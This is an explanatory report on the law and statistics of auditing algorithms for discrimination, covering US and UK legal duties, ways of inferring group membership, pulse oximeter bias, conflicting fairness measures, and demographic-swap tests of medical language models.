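In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. It told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review the regulations behind them. The order argues that the threat of liability pushes organisations to consider race and balance their results by group, and that this is unfair to individuals. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute, and it does not change state law or stop private lawsuits.

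Legal duties have changed most in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by lenders, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, implements it through Regulation B. For decades, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful because of its results (disparate impact). In April 2026, the Bureau amended the regulation to end disparate-impact liability under the Act from 21 July.

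The lender in the example approved 800 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 200 of 1,000 from another. Under the old regulation, an applicant could point to that disparity, and the lender would have had to show a business need for its rule. The applicant could still have won by showing that a less discriminatory rule would meet the same need. Under the new regulation, the applicant has to show that the lender treated people differently because of a protected characteristic. Deliberately using a stand-in for race, such as postcode, remains unlawful, but a model can learn to use one from its training data without anyone intending it, which leaves the applicant with no intent to prove.

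When the Bureau proposed the change in 2025, it argued that the Act lacks the wording about effects on which the Supreme Court has relied to allow disparate-impact claims under other statutes. Opponents reply that Congress knew of the effects test when it amended the Act in 1976, and that its committees endorsed it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a court could side with the opponents. Even then, lenders would have some protection for what they did in the meantime, because the Act shields anyone who relied in good faith on the Bureau's rules.

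Two other sources of law still cover unintended effects. The Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages as well as rentals, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. A bank therefore has to consider such effects in its mortgage model, although Regulation B no longer requires this for its car loans. State law can go further. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. She alleged that the company's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test for such effects. Banks also have to consider their regulators' guidance on models.

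In medicine, the important provision is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to *patient care decision support tools*, a term that covers both AI and paper flowcharts. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination each tool poses. A compliance officer checking these duties in December 2026 also needs to read the June 2026 notice on the rule.

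The ward alert very likely uses age, so the hospital would have to examine it. But the duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, so a hospital that looked only for race among them would have missed the care-management algorithm. The rule's general ban on discrimination applies regardless of inputs, but it is hard to enforce against unintended effects. Federal agencies now give such cases low priority, and in 2001 the Supreme Court barred private lawsuits over disparate impact under the main civil rights statute that Section 1557 relies on for race. Separate federal rules on health software cover what developers disclose.

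In public services, the legal duties depend on who runs the service. For federal agencies, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, set minimum safeguards for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. If they did not, they had to stop using the system. Senior officials can waive these requirements in writing. The memorandum does not bind the state and local offices that administer many American benefits.

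Colorado tried to fill part of that gap with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about lending, healthcare, housing and government services, among others. Governor Jared Polis signed it but worried about compliance costs and the effect on a growing industry, and objected that it regulated results regardless of intent. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with rights to notice and review.

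Polis's objection about intent is the same one the federal government makes to disparate impact. It suits human decisions better than automated ones. A loan officer who dislikes a group may leave evidence in emails or in how they treat similar applicants, but with a model trained on old decisions, the evidence is mainly its results. The worry about cost is more persuasive for a small firm that buys a finished product and cannot inspect it, though that is a reason to put more of the duty on developers. New York City's audit law is narrower. It covers tools for hiring and promotion and would not apply to any of the systems discussed here.

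### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its *public sector equality duty* has been in force since 2011. This duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It covers England, Scotland and Wales, and also binds private firms when they carry out public functions. A state hospital has to comply both when it buys the alert and while it uses it.

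The Court of Appeal showed in 2020 how demanding this duty can be. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition cameras. The court found a breach, even without clear evidence that the software was biased, because the force had never done enough to satisfy itself that the software did not perform worse for people of a particular race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that the secrecy did not excuse the police, who could not pass their duty on to a supplier.

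A hospital in the same position would have to ask the alert's developer for its miss rates by group. If the developer refused, the hospital could test the alert on its own patients or buy a different one, but it could not rely on the 73% average alone. Parliament did not mention algorithms when it enacted this duty, but it is a stronger obligation to look for disparities than any AI-specific duty that currently applies in the EU.

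The duty is weaker once a hospital has found the 40%. If the hospital considers the figure seriously and decides to keep using the alert, it may have had due regard, although patients could still argue that the result is unlawful indirect discrimination. Enforcement usually depends on someone with the money and information to go to court, normally within three months of the decision, and most patients would not know by then that the hospital had bought the alert.

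The duty does not cover a private lender's ordinary business, but the Equality Act's ban on indirect discrimination does. This ban resembles the disparate-impact rule that American lenders no longer face under Regulation B. If a lender's model disadvantages a protected group, the lender must show that the model is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as avoiding loans that people cannot repay.

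Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry in 2025 into whether existing law protects people's rights well enough from AI, and it reported in September 2026. Its recommendations do not bind hospitals or lenders, whose legal duties change only if the government or Parliament acts. Ministers are expected to reply to the recommendations.

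## Getting data on the groups to be compared

A hospital trying to meet its equality duty may be unable to work out the 40% figure. To do so, it has to sort the patients who became seriously ill by group and count how many the alert missed in each. If nobody recorded the patients' groups, the hospital has only its 73% average, and the developer can truthfully say that it knows of no disparity.

The law limits the data that many organisations can collect or use to compare groups. American lenders must ask mortgage applicants about race, but Regulation B forbids them to ask in most other lending, with narrow exceptions such as some tests of their own compliance. The rationale is that a lender cannot discriminate on a characteristic it does not know. In Europe, data protection law bans the use of *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception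 applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so they are easier to compare than ethnicity or disability.

Health records usually have a field for ethnicity, but staff may leave it blank, guess, or choose "other". The Nuffield Trust, a British health research body, reported in 2021 that hospitals in England sometimes recorded different ethnic groups for the same patient, and that such errors were more common for minorities.

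Blank fields distort a comparison most when they are linked to the outcome. Suppose 100 patients from the group became seriously ill and the alert missed 40 of them. Thirty of the 100 have no ethnicity code, because they arrived as emergencies and nobody asked, and the alert missed 20 of those 30. The hospital can identify only the other 70 as members of the group, and the alert missed 20 of them. It therefore calculates a miss rate of 29% for the group instead of 40%, which is close to its overall rate of 27%.

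### Asking, linking or using a third party

The best source of this data is usually the person concerned. People know their own ethnicity and disabilities better than a clerk does, and they can refuse to answer if an organisation asks them openly. Some will refuse, often because they suspect the answer will count against them, and those who do may be the people the system treats worst. A benefits office can ease that fear by asking on a separate form that its caseworkers never see, but this doesn't help it test decisions it has already made.

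For past decisions, an organisation can link its records to others that show which group each person belongs to, such as a census. Nobody has to fill in a form, and the results cover people who would not have replied. However, linking carries over any mistakes in the other records, and it tends to fail for people who move often or whose names officials spell in several ways. It also uses information for a purpose that people may not have expected when they gave it.

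If people would not trust a lender with data on their ethnicity, a third party such as a statistics agency could hold it. The lender would send the agency its decisions under coded identifiers, and the agency would match them to each person's ethnic group and return only the approval rate for each group, so the lender's staff would never learn anyone's ethnicity. Setting this up takes time and money, and the agency has to withhold figures for very small groups, since a rate based on three people could reveal who they are.

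### Inferring group from surname and address

The cheapest option is to infer group membership from information the organisation already has. This covers everyone, including past applicants, and needs no one's cooperation. The usual American method combines surname and address using Bayes' rule, which updates a starting probability given new evidence.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. An applicant with that surname lives in a district that is home to 0.1% of everyone in A and 0.3% of everyone in B. The analyst multiplies each starting share by the chance that a member of that group lives there:

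- Group A: 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006
- Group B: 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012

The two add up to 0.0018, so the chance that the applicant belongs to A is 0.0006 ÷ 0.0018, or one-third, and the chance of B is two-thirds. The surname alone made A more likely, but adding the address makes B more likely. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people with this surname are spread across districts in the same way as everyone else. The estimate would be wrong if one large family from group A with this surname had settled in the district.

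Even when the probabilities are right, the disparity an analyst calculates from them can be badly wrong. Suppose a lender has 180 applicants who each have a one-third chance of belonging to group A and a two-thirds chance of belonging to group B, and another 180 with the opposite odds. In both sets, it approves 90% of applicants from A and 60% from B, a gap of 30 points, so it approves 126 of the first 180 people (70%) and 144 of the second (80%). An analyst who assigns everyone to their likelier group will report a gap of 10 points. One who divides each applicant between the groups according to the probabilities will get about 77% for A and 73% for B, a gap of just over three points.

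The error can also go the other way. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues tested both approaches on American mortgage applications in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), using location to infer race. Assigning people to a group generally exaggerated the disparity, and the size of the error depended heavily on how sure the analyst had to be before assigning anyone. One likely reason is that the people easiest to classify live in segregated neighbourhoods, where incomes may also be lower. Weighting by probability tended to understate the disparity. This happens when members of one group do worse than other people with the same surname and address, which is the kind of unequal treatment an auditor most wants to find.

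Inference can still reveal a large disparity. The American tax authority does not ask taxpayers their race, so Hadi Elzayn and colleagues inferred it for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023). They used two estimates that should fall on either side of the true disparity, and checked the conditions for this on voters who had stated their race. They concluded that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. A lender that must infer applicants' groups should also report a range, and should never use a guess about an applicant's group to decide their application.

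European privacy law still applies to sensitive facts that are inferred rather than collected directly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact can itself count as sensitive.

### The EU rule on sensitive data

The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI. The European Union explains that deployers can cause bias too, and that tools for scoring permit or licence applications can exclude groups from public services. A European hospital can therefore use sensitive data to test its own alert for bias.

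Any such use must be strictly necessary. The organisation must show that it could not find and correct the bias effectively with other data, including anonymised or synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones), and record why. It must protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and restrict who can see them. It may not pass them to other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

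The hospital could not use synthetic records to check whether the ward alert had missed real patients. It might be able to use anonymised records if it kept only each patient's group, the alert's output and what happened next. It would probably have to try anonymised records first if the group was large. The hospital could more easily justify using identifiable records for patients with a rare blood disorder on a single ward, because they could still be identified after their names were removed.

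The ban on sharing data makes it harder to use a third party. A lender that already holds ethnicity data apparently cannot send them to an outside agency under this article. An agency could collect the data itself and return only totals, but it would need another legal basis, such as consent, because the article covers only developers and deployers. Because of the deletion requirement, a hospital that wants to check a year later whether its repair has lasted may have to collect the data and justify using them again.

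Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment extends the permission but does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias once their main duties start, but deployers can choose not to look.

The privacy objection is that sensitive data can leak, or officials can use it against the people it describes. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used applicants' nationality in its risk model, and the privacy regulator later fined it for misusing such data. According to the National Law Review, when the European Commission proposed a looser test than strict necessity for using sensitive data, the EU's data protection bodies asked legislators to keep the strict test, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. Cooley notes that legislators restored it.

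The Dutch case is a good reason to keep such data away from the staff and models that make decisions, but not to go without the data altogether. Researchers could not have found the disparity in the American care-management algorithm, which did not use race as an input, without the hospital's records of patients' race.

### When the measurements are biased

Knowing everyone's group is not enough to compare groups if the system's inputs are less accurate for some of them. For example, a ward alert very likely uses blood oxygen readings from pulse oximeters, which can be less accurate for patients with darker skin because darker skin absorbs more of the light these devices rely on.

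In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured directly in arterial blood within ten minutes. For readings of 92% to 96%, they counted how often the true level was below 88%, which is dangerously low. At the university's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan results for age, sex and cardiovascular illness made almost no difference. The researchers had to rely on patients' self-reported race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.

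*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same problem in less seriously ill patients, on general wards in American veterans' hospitals. It also found that checking the oximeter once against a blood test does not fully solve the problem. Even when the two had recently agreed, a later normal reading was less reliable for Black patients than for white patients.

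During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors used oxygen levels to decide who should get certain treatments, and overestimates by pulse oximeters delayed recognition that Black and Hispanic patients qualified, according to *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*. The effect on those patients' health is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with undetected low oxygen do worse, but too few comparable studies for firm conclusions about differences between racial groups.

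Oximeters may also distort diagnosis. Sleep clinics often count an interruption in breathing towards the severity of sleep apnoea only if blood oxygen falls by a set amount. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Azarbarzin and colleagues found the share of interruptions meeting this standard was about 20% lower in Black than in white participants. Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable gap, which suggests that the oxygen-based method is at fault.

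An oximeter that reads too high can cause an alert to miss a sick patient and can also hide that miss from an audit. Suppose the hospital defines serious illness partly by low oximeter readings. If a patient's reading stays at 93% while the true oxygen level falls to 87%, the test data may label the patient as not seriously ill, so the audit won't count a miss. To find such patients, the hospital needs a measurement without the same fault, such as an arterial blood test. Doctors mostly order these tests for patients they are already worried about, so the existing results are not a random sample.

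The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in 2021 that skin colour can affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters. Its 2013 guidance had allowed manufacturers to test them on as few as two people with dark skin. The FDA's draft replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of skin tone. The average error should differ between bands by less than 3.5 percentage points when the true blood oxygen level is 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 percentage points above that.

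These limits would be useful, but the guidance is still a non-binding draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the final version was only a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027. Researchers quoted in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* call the draft a great step forward but warn of unintended consequences if the agency does not refine it. They note that the problem was first reported nearly 40 years ago. Tests on healthy volunteers also leave out people with poor circulation, which the FDA's advisers think explains part of the difference in performance.

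### Describing a dataset and finding enough cases

A developer who receives a table of oxygen readings cannot tell from the numbers that some are less reliable than others. In December 2024, Joseph Alderman and colleagues published STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations on health data used in AI, which are meant to make such limitations known. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them.

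Some of the recommendations are for people who assemble a dataset. They should explain where the data came from, which groups it includes and how they defined those groups, who may be missing, and what errors or biases they know about. The rest are for people who use the data to build or test a system. They should decide which groups matter for the intended use, compare performance across them, and report what they have done about any shortcomings. For the ward alert, a good description of the data would show that 30% of the group's ill patients had no ethnicity code and that the oxygen readings came from oximeters.

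The recommendations are voluntary, and the authors intend them to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist. Current practice falls well short of them. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 95.5% of 691 FDA-cleared devices had no demographic reporting.

A well-described, representative dataset can still be too small. Suppose the hospital tests its alert on 2,000 patients, of whom 100 (5%) belong to the group, the same share as in the local population. If 4% of those 100 become seriously ill, the hospital has four cases from which to estimate the group's miss rate. Each patient the alert misses adds 25 percentage points to that rate. If it misses two, the confidence interval, a range of rates compatible with the data, runs from about 7% to 93%.

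At those rates, a representative sample would need 50,000 patients to include 100 ill patients from the group. The hospital could more efficiently include extra patients from the group on purpose, as the FDA's draft does with its quotas for skin tone, and then weight the results when calculating an overall average. It could also use several years of records or combine its data with other hospitals', but older records may reflect different care, and combined data could hide a failure at only one hospital. If the group is still too small, the hospital should report that it does not know the group's miss rate, rather than that it found no disparity.

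## Choosing fairness measures and limits

Suppose the hospital has filled in its missing ethnicity codes and now has complete records for 10,000 patients, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. The alert misses 40% of the patients in group B who become seriously ill. The hospital can compare the groups in several ways, and which group the alert treats worse depends on the comparison used.

### Five measures and the harms they capture

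- *Selection rate* is the share of a group that the system flags. It captures unequal access to whatever a flag brings, such as a nurse's visit, or unequal exposure to it if the flag brings a fraud investigation.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags. Low sensitivity means that people who need help go without it.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that the system wrongly flags. It captures the burden on people whom the system should have left alone.
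- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are true cases. When it is low, staff waste time and may stop trusting the flags.
- *Calibration* is the match between scores and outcomes. If the alert gives a set of patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them should become ill, whichever group they belong to. Where this fails for one group, staff who rely on the number will misjudge that group's patients.

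The alert's results allow the hospital to calculate the first four. Calibration would also require each patient's score.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Seriously ill | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Ill patients caught | 640 | 240 | 880 |
| False alarms | 360 | 80 | 440 |
| Base rate | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Selection rate | 12.5% | 16% | 13.2% |
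| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 73% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 64% | 75% | 67% |

The alert serves B much worse on sensitivity, since it misses 40% of B's ill patients and 20% of A's. The false positive rate is the same in both groups. The alert serves A worse on selection rate and precision, since it flags a smaller share of A's patients and a larger share of A's alarms are false.

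People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. If 20 of every 1,000 benefits claimants commit fraud, a model that catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5% will flag 16 fraudulent claimants and 49 honest ones. About three-quarters of the people it flags for investigation are therefore honest, even though it flags only 5% of honest claimants.

*Demographic parity* means equal selection rates, *equal opportunity* means equal sensitivity, and *predictive parity* means equal precision. *Equalised odds* means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates.

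Organisations should use the hazard analysis to decide which measure matters most. On the ward, the worst error is a missed case, so the hospital should put sensitivity first and also monitor false alarms, which take up nurses' time. A benefits office should put the false positive rate and precision first. A lender cannot count the reliable borrowers it refuses, so it has to rely on approval rates and on calibration among the people it approved.

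### The four-fifths test

The best-known limit on a disparity comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted hiring guidelines under which officials generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Auditors have since used the test for other purposes, and New York City requires auditors of hiring tools to calculate a similar ratio.

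On the ward, the alert selects 12.5% of A's patients and 16% of B's, a ratio of 0.78, which is just below the limit. The test therefore marks A as the group selected too rarely, although the alert misses B's ill patients twice as often. The test picks the wrong group because B's patients are twice as likely to become ill, and a selection rate does not account for need.

A hospital that tried to pass the test could easily do harm. If the alert caught only 220 of B's ill patients instead of 240, B's selection rate would fall to 15% and the ratio would rise to 0.83, high enough to pass. If the developer instead raised B's sensitivity to 80% without adding any false alarms, the ratio would drop to 0.63.

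The test makes more sense in hiring, where an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Even there, the EEOC did not intend it as a mechanical rule. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. If an employer has kept no data and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

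The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has since submitted a withdrawal proposal for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's published agenda had projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Auditors could still calculate the ratio after a withdrawal, but it would have less official standing.

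### Why the measures conflict

The hospital might hope to repair the alert so that every measure is equal in both groups. Simple arithmetic rules this out. Take a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*:

1. The group contains *Np* true cases, and the system catches *Np* × sensitivity of them.
2. For each case it catches, the system raises (1 − precision) / precision false alarms. At a precision of 64%, for example, 36 false alarms accompany every 64 caught cases.
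3. The false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of non-cases, which is *N*(1 − *p*).

The *N* cancels, leaving:

**False positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity**

For group A, this gives (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.36 / 0.64) × 0.8, or 5%, as in the table. If the developer gives B the same precision (64%) and sensitivity (80%), B's false positive rate has to be (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.36 / 0.64) × 0.8, or 11.25%, because its base rate is 20%. In B, the alert would then catch 80 more ill patients and raise 100 more false alarms.

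The developer could instead equalise sensitivity at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%. Precision would then be 64% for A and 80% for B. Sensitivity, the false positive rate and precision can all be equal across both groups only if the base rates are equal or the system produces no false positives (or, trivially, detects no true cases).

In May 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported on COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, they found that it had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because it met other standards. According to Ramadan and colleagues, ProPublica judged fairness by equality of error rates, while Northpointe judged it by predictive parity and equal accuracy.

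Both sides could be right about the figures, because a larger share of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, at least as measured by new arrests. That autumn, Alexandra Chouldechova used the identity above in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) to show that when base rates differ, a tool with equal precision across groups must have unequal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score calibrated in each group must have averages that differ between the groups among people who have the predicted outcome, among those who don't, or both.

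People still disagree about how much these results rule out. They rule out exact equality on every measure, but how far the groups must differ depends on the gap in their base rates. If 12% of B's patients became ill instead of 20%, equal precision and sensitivity would require a false positive rate of 6.1% in B against 5% in A, a difference few hospitals would worry about.

A more fundamental disagreement is whether unequal error rates are unfair at all. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that they need not be. In his example, people in two rooms each carry a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses those chances perfectly. If the coins in one room happen to favour heads more than those in the other, error rates will usually differ between the rooms, even though the predictor applies the same accurate standard to everyone. Hedden thinks that, of the usual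 statistical measures, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness.

The argument shows that a gap in error rates does not always prove bias. It applies less well to the ward, because it assumes that the predictor estimates everyone's risk equally well. The alert may estimate risk less accurately for B's patients, for instance because their oxygen readings are less reliable. Checking calibration would not reveal this. If 20% of B's patients become ill, a developer could give every patient in B a score of 20%, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which of them to check.

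The base rates may also be wrong, since arrests and hospital records are imperfect measures. A developer who explains a disparity by pointing to different base rates should therefore have to show that those rates are accurate.

The impossibility results show that the developer cannot equalise every fairness measure at once. They do not rule out catching 80% of the ill patients in both groups, so they do not excuse the alert's present performance.

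### Uncertainty, overlapping groups and repeated tests

The hospital needs to know how far chance could have moved its figures, because they come from a limited number of patients. For a sensitivity *s* measured on *n* ill patients, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*). B's 60%, measured on 400 ill patients, has a margin of about five points either way. If the hospital had measured 60% on only 40 ill patients, the margin would be about 15 points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Halving the margin requires four times as many ill patients.

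The margin of error for the gap between two groups is larger than either group's own margin, but smaller than the two added together. The 20-point gap between A and B has a margin of five to six points, so it is almost certainly real. In a hospital a tenth of the size with the same rates, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points.

A hospital can nearly always report no significant difference between groups if it tests too few people. An *equivalence test* instead requires the hospital to show that any gap is too small to matter. The hospital sets a margin beforehand, say five points, and claims equality only if the whole plausible range for the gap lies within it. With little data, that range will be too wide and the hospital will fail the test.

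Comparing A with B, and men with women, can also hide failures in overlapping groups, such as women in A. Suppose 100 people become ill in each of four groups, and the alert catches 80 of A's men, 60 of A's women, 60 of B's men and 80 of B's women. It catches 70% of people in A, in B, among men and among women. Only comparing all four groups would reveal that it misses 40% of A's women and 40% of B's men. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested language models on emergency triage and found differences of this kind between combinations of sex and race.

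Testing every combination of characteristics soon leaves too few people in each group for precise estimates. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,200 ill patients would average 30 per combination. The margin of error for a typical group would be about 16 percentage points.

Testing 40 groups also produces false findings. At the usual 5% threshold, a system with no real differences between groups would still show about two significant ones, and the chance of at least one would be 87% if the tests were independent. Among the available corrections, the Holm method limits the chance of any false finding. Methods that control the *false discovery rate* are less strict, because they limit the expected share of findings that are false.

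These corrections make real differences harder to detect, which matters more in safety work than in most research. If the hospital misses a real failure, patients may die, while checking a false lead takes an analyst a few days. The hospital can reasonably treat differences found without correction as leads to test on new data, and require a correction before anyone publishes a claim that the system is biased. In both cases, it should list the groups and tests before looking at the results, and then report the results of every test.

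The groups most at risk may not be demographic. Ruffle and colleagues tested 18 models that outline brain tumours on scans from 648 patients. Accuracy varied more between patients than between models. Tumour type and the extent of surgery had large effects, and the models did much worse on patients who had only had a biopsy. Sex had a small effect, and age had a small and inconsistent one, so a hospital that compared only protected groups would have missed the largest failures.

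### Setting a limit

Once the hospital has chosen sensitivity as its main measure, it has to decide what result would be unacceptable. It can limit the ratio between groups, as the four-fifths test does, or set a minimum sensitivity for every group.

A ratio is easy to calculate and compare across systems, but its result depends on whether the hospital counts the patients caught or the patients missed. B's sensitivity is 75% of A's, which looks like a moderate shortfall, but its miss rate is double A's. The contrast is greater when errors are rarer. Miss rates of 1% and 2% also differ by a factor of two, while the corresponding sensitivities of 99% and 98% are almost equal.

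A ratio also doesn't measure how well the system works. An alert that caught 40% of A's ill patients and 38% of B's would pass a four-fifths limit on sensitivity, though it would miss most ill patients in both groups. The hospital could even meet the limit by making the alert worse for A. If the alert's sensitivity in A fell from 80% to 75%, the ratio would reach 0.8, but the alert would miss 40 more ill patients in A and catch no more in B.

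A minimum sensitivity for the worst-served group avoids this, because making the alert less sensitive for A doesn't help B reach the minimum. If the hospital required 75% sensitivity in every group, the alert would have to catch at least 300 of B's 400 ill patients, 60 more than it does now.

A minimum allows any gap between groups that both meet it. An alert that caught 95% of cases in group A and 75% in group B would pass, though B's patients could reasonably ask why the developer had not improved it further for them. A minimum may also be too high for a group whose illness is hard to detect. Withdrawing the alert from that group would be a mistake if nurses would catch even fewer cases without it.

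For a safety claim, the hospital should first set a minimum sensitivity for each group, because a patient in B is endangered when the alert misses their decline, however well it works in A. The minimum should be no lower than what current care achieves for that group, and higher if the hazard is severe. A limit on the gap between groups can then trigger an investigation even when both are above the minimum. The hospital also needs a ceiling on false alarms, because an alert that flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity.

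The limit should apply to the bottom of the plausible range, not to the measured figure, because a system tested on a small sample could otherwise pass by luck. If an alert truly catches 80% of a group's ill patients, the hospital would need a sample of roughly 250 ill patients from that group before the bottom of the range would normally reach 75%. For smaller groups, it would have to gather more data or say openly that it was accepting the risk without enough evidence.

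### Testing systems that write text

The measures above need a flag and a known outcome, but there may be neither when the system is a *language model*, which produces text in response to a prompt. Suppose the hospital adds one to the alert to summarise a flagged patient's notes and suggest what to do next. There may be no single correct suggestion, so the hospital cannot simply count errors.

Testers can check whether a medical AI's suggestion depends on the group a patient belongs to by changing only that group in a case and comparing the answers. This test follows from *individual fairness*, which Ramadan and colleagues define as making the same decision for two people whose data differ only in a protected characteristic.

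Tests that change a patient's gender need care, because the first name can also affect the model's answer. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, changes gender and first name together while keeping the patient's symptoms, vital signs, history, medication and allergies fixed. To separate the two effects, one version changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to a man but keeps the name, another replaces Keisha with Aaliyah and changes nothing else, and a third removes both name and gender but keeps the age. If swapping Keisha for Aaliyah changes the answer, the model is reacting to something other than race or gender, because both names suggest a Black woman.

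In the largest early test of this kind in medicine, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans significantly more often for patients labelled as high-income. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reported that these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

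For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* restates this as six to seven times as often as for other groups, which is a different comparison. The original baseline, which came from physicians, matters because a model could recommend far too many assessments for everyone and still treat all groups alike. Asking the models to avoid bias may help a little. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* notes that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

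In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Purkayastha and colleagues added a short demographic description to medical questions and found that this changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%). With some descriptions, a medical model called OpenBioLLM changed more than 60% of its answers. Because the descriptions were deliberately artificial, Purkayastha and colleagues present these figures as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

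A figure like 20.3% is hard to interpret without a *noise floor*, which is how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which six models changed their decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of exact repetitions. A 20% change would be alarming in the most consistent of those models but unremarkable in the least consistent. Few audits report the noise floor, and *EQUITRIAGE* leaves repeat tests on four models to future work.

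In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested whether a patient's race or sex changed the answers of 17 models, some of them in several configurations. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. Each case described a patient in pain and had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They compared every version with the same case about a white man, and none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Changing the patient's race or sex altered an answer about as often as asking the same question again.

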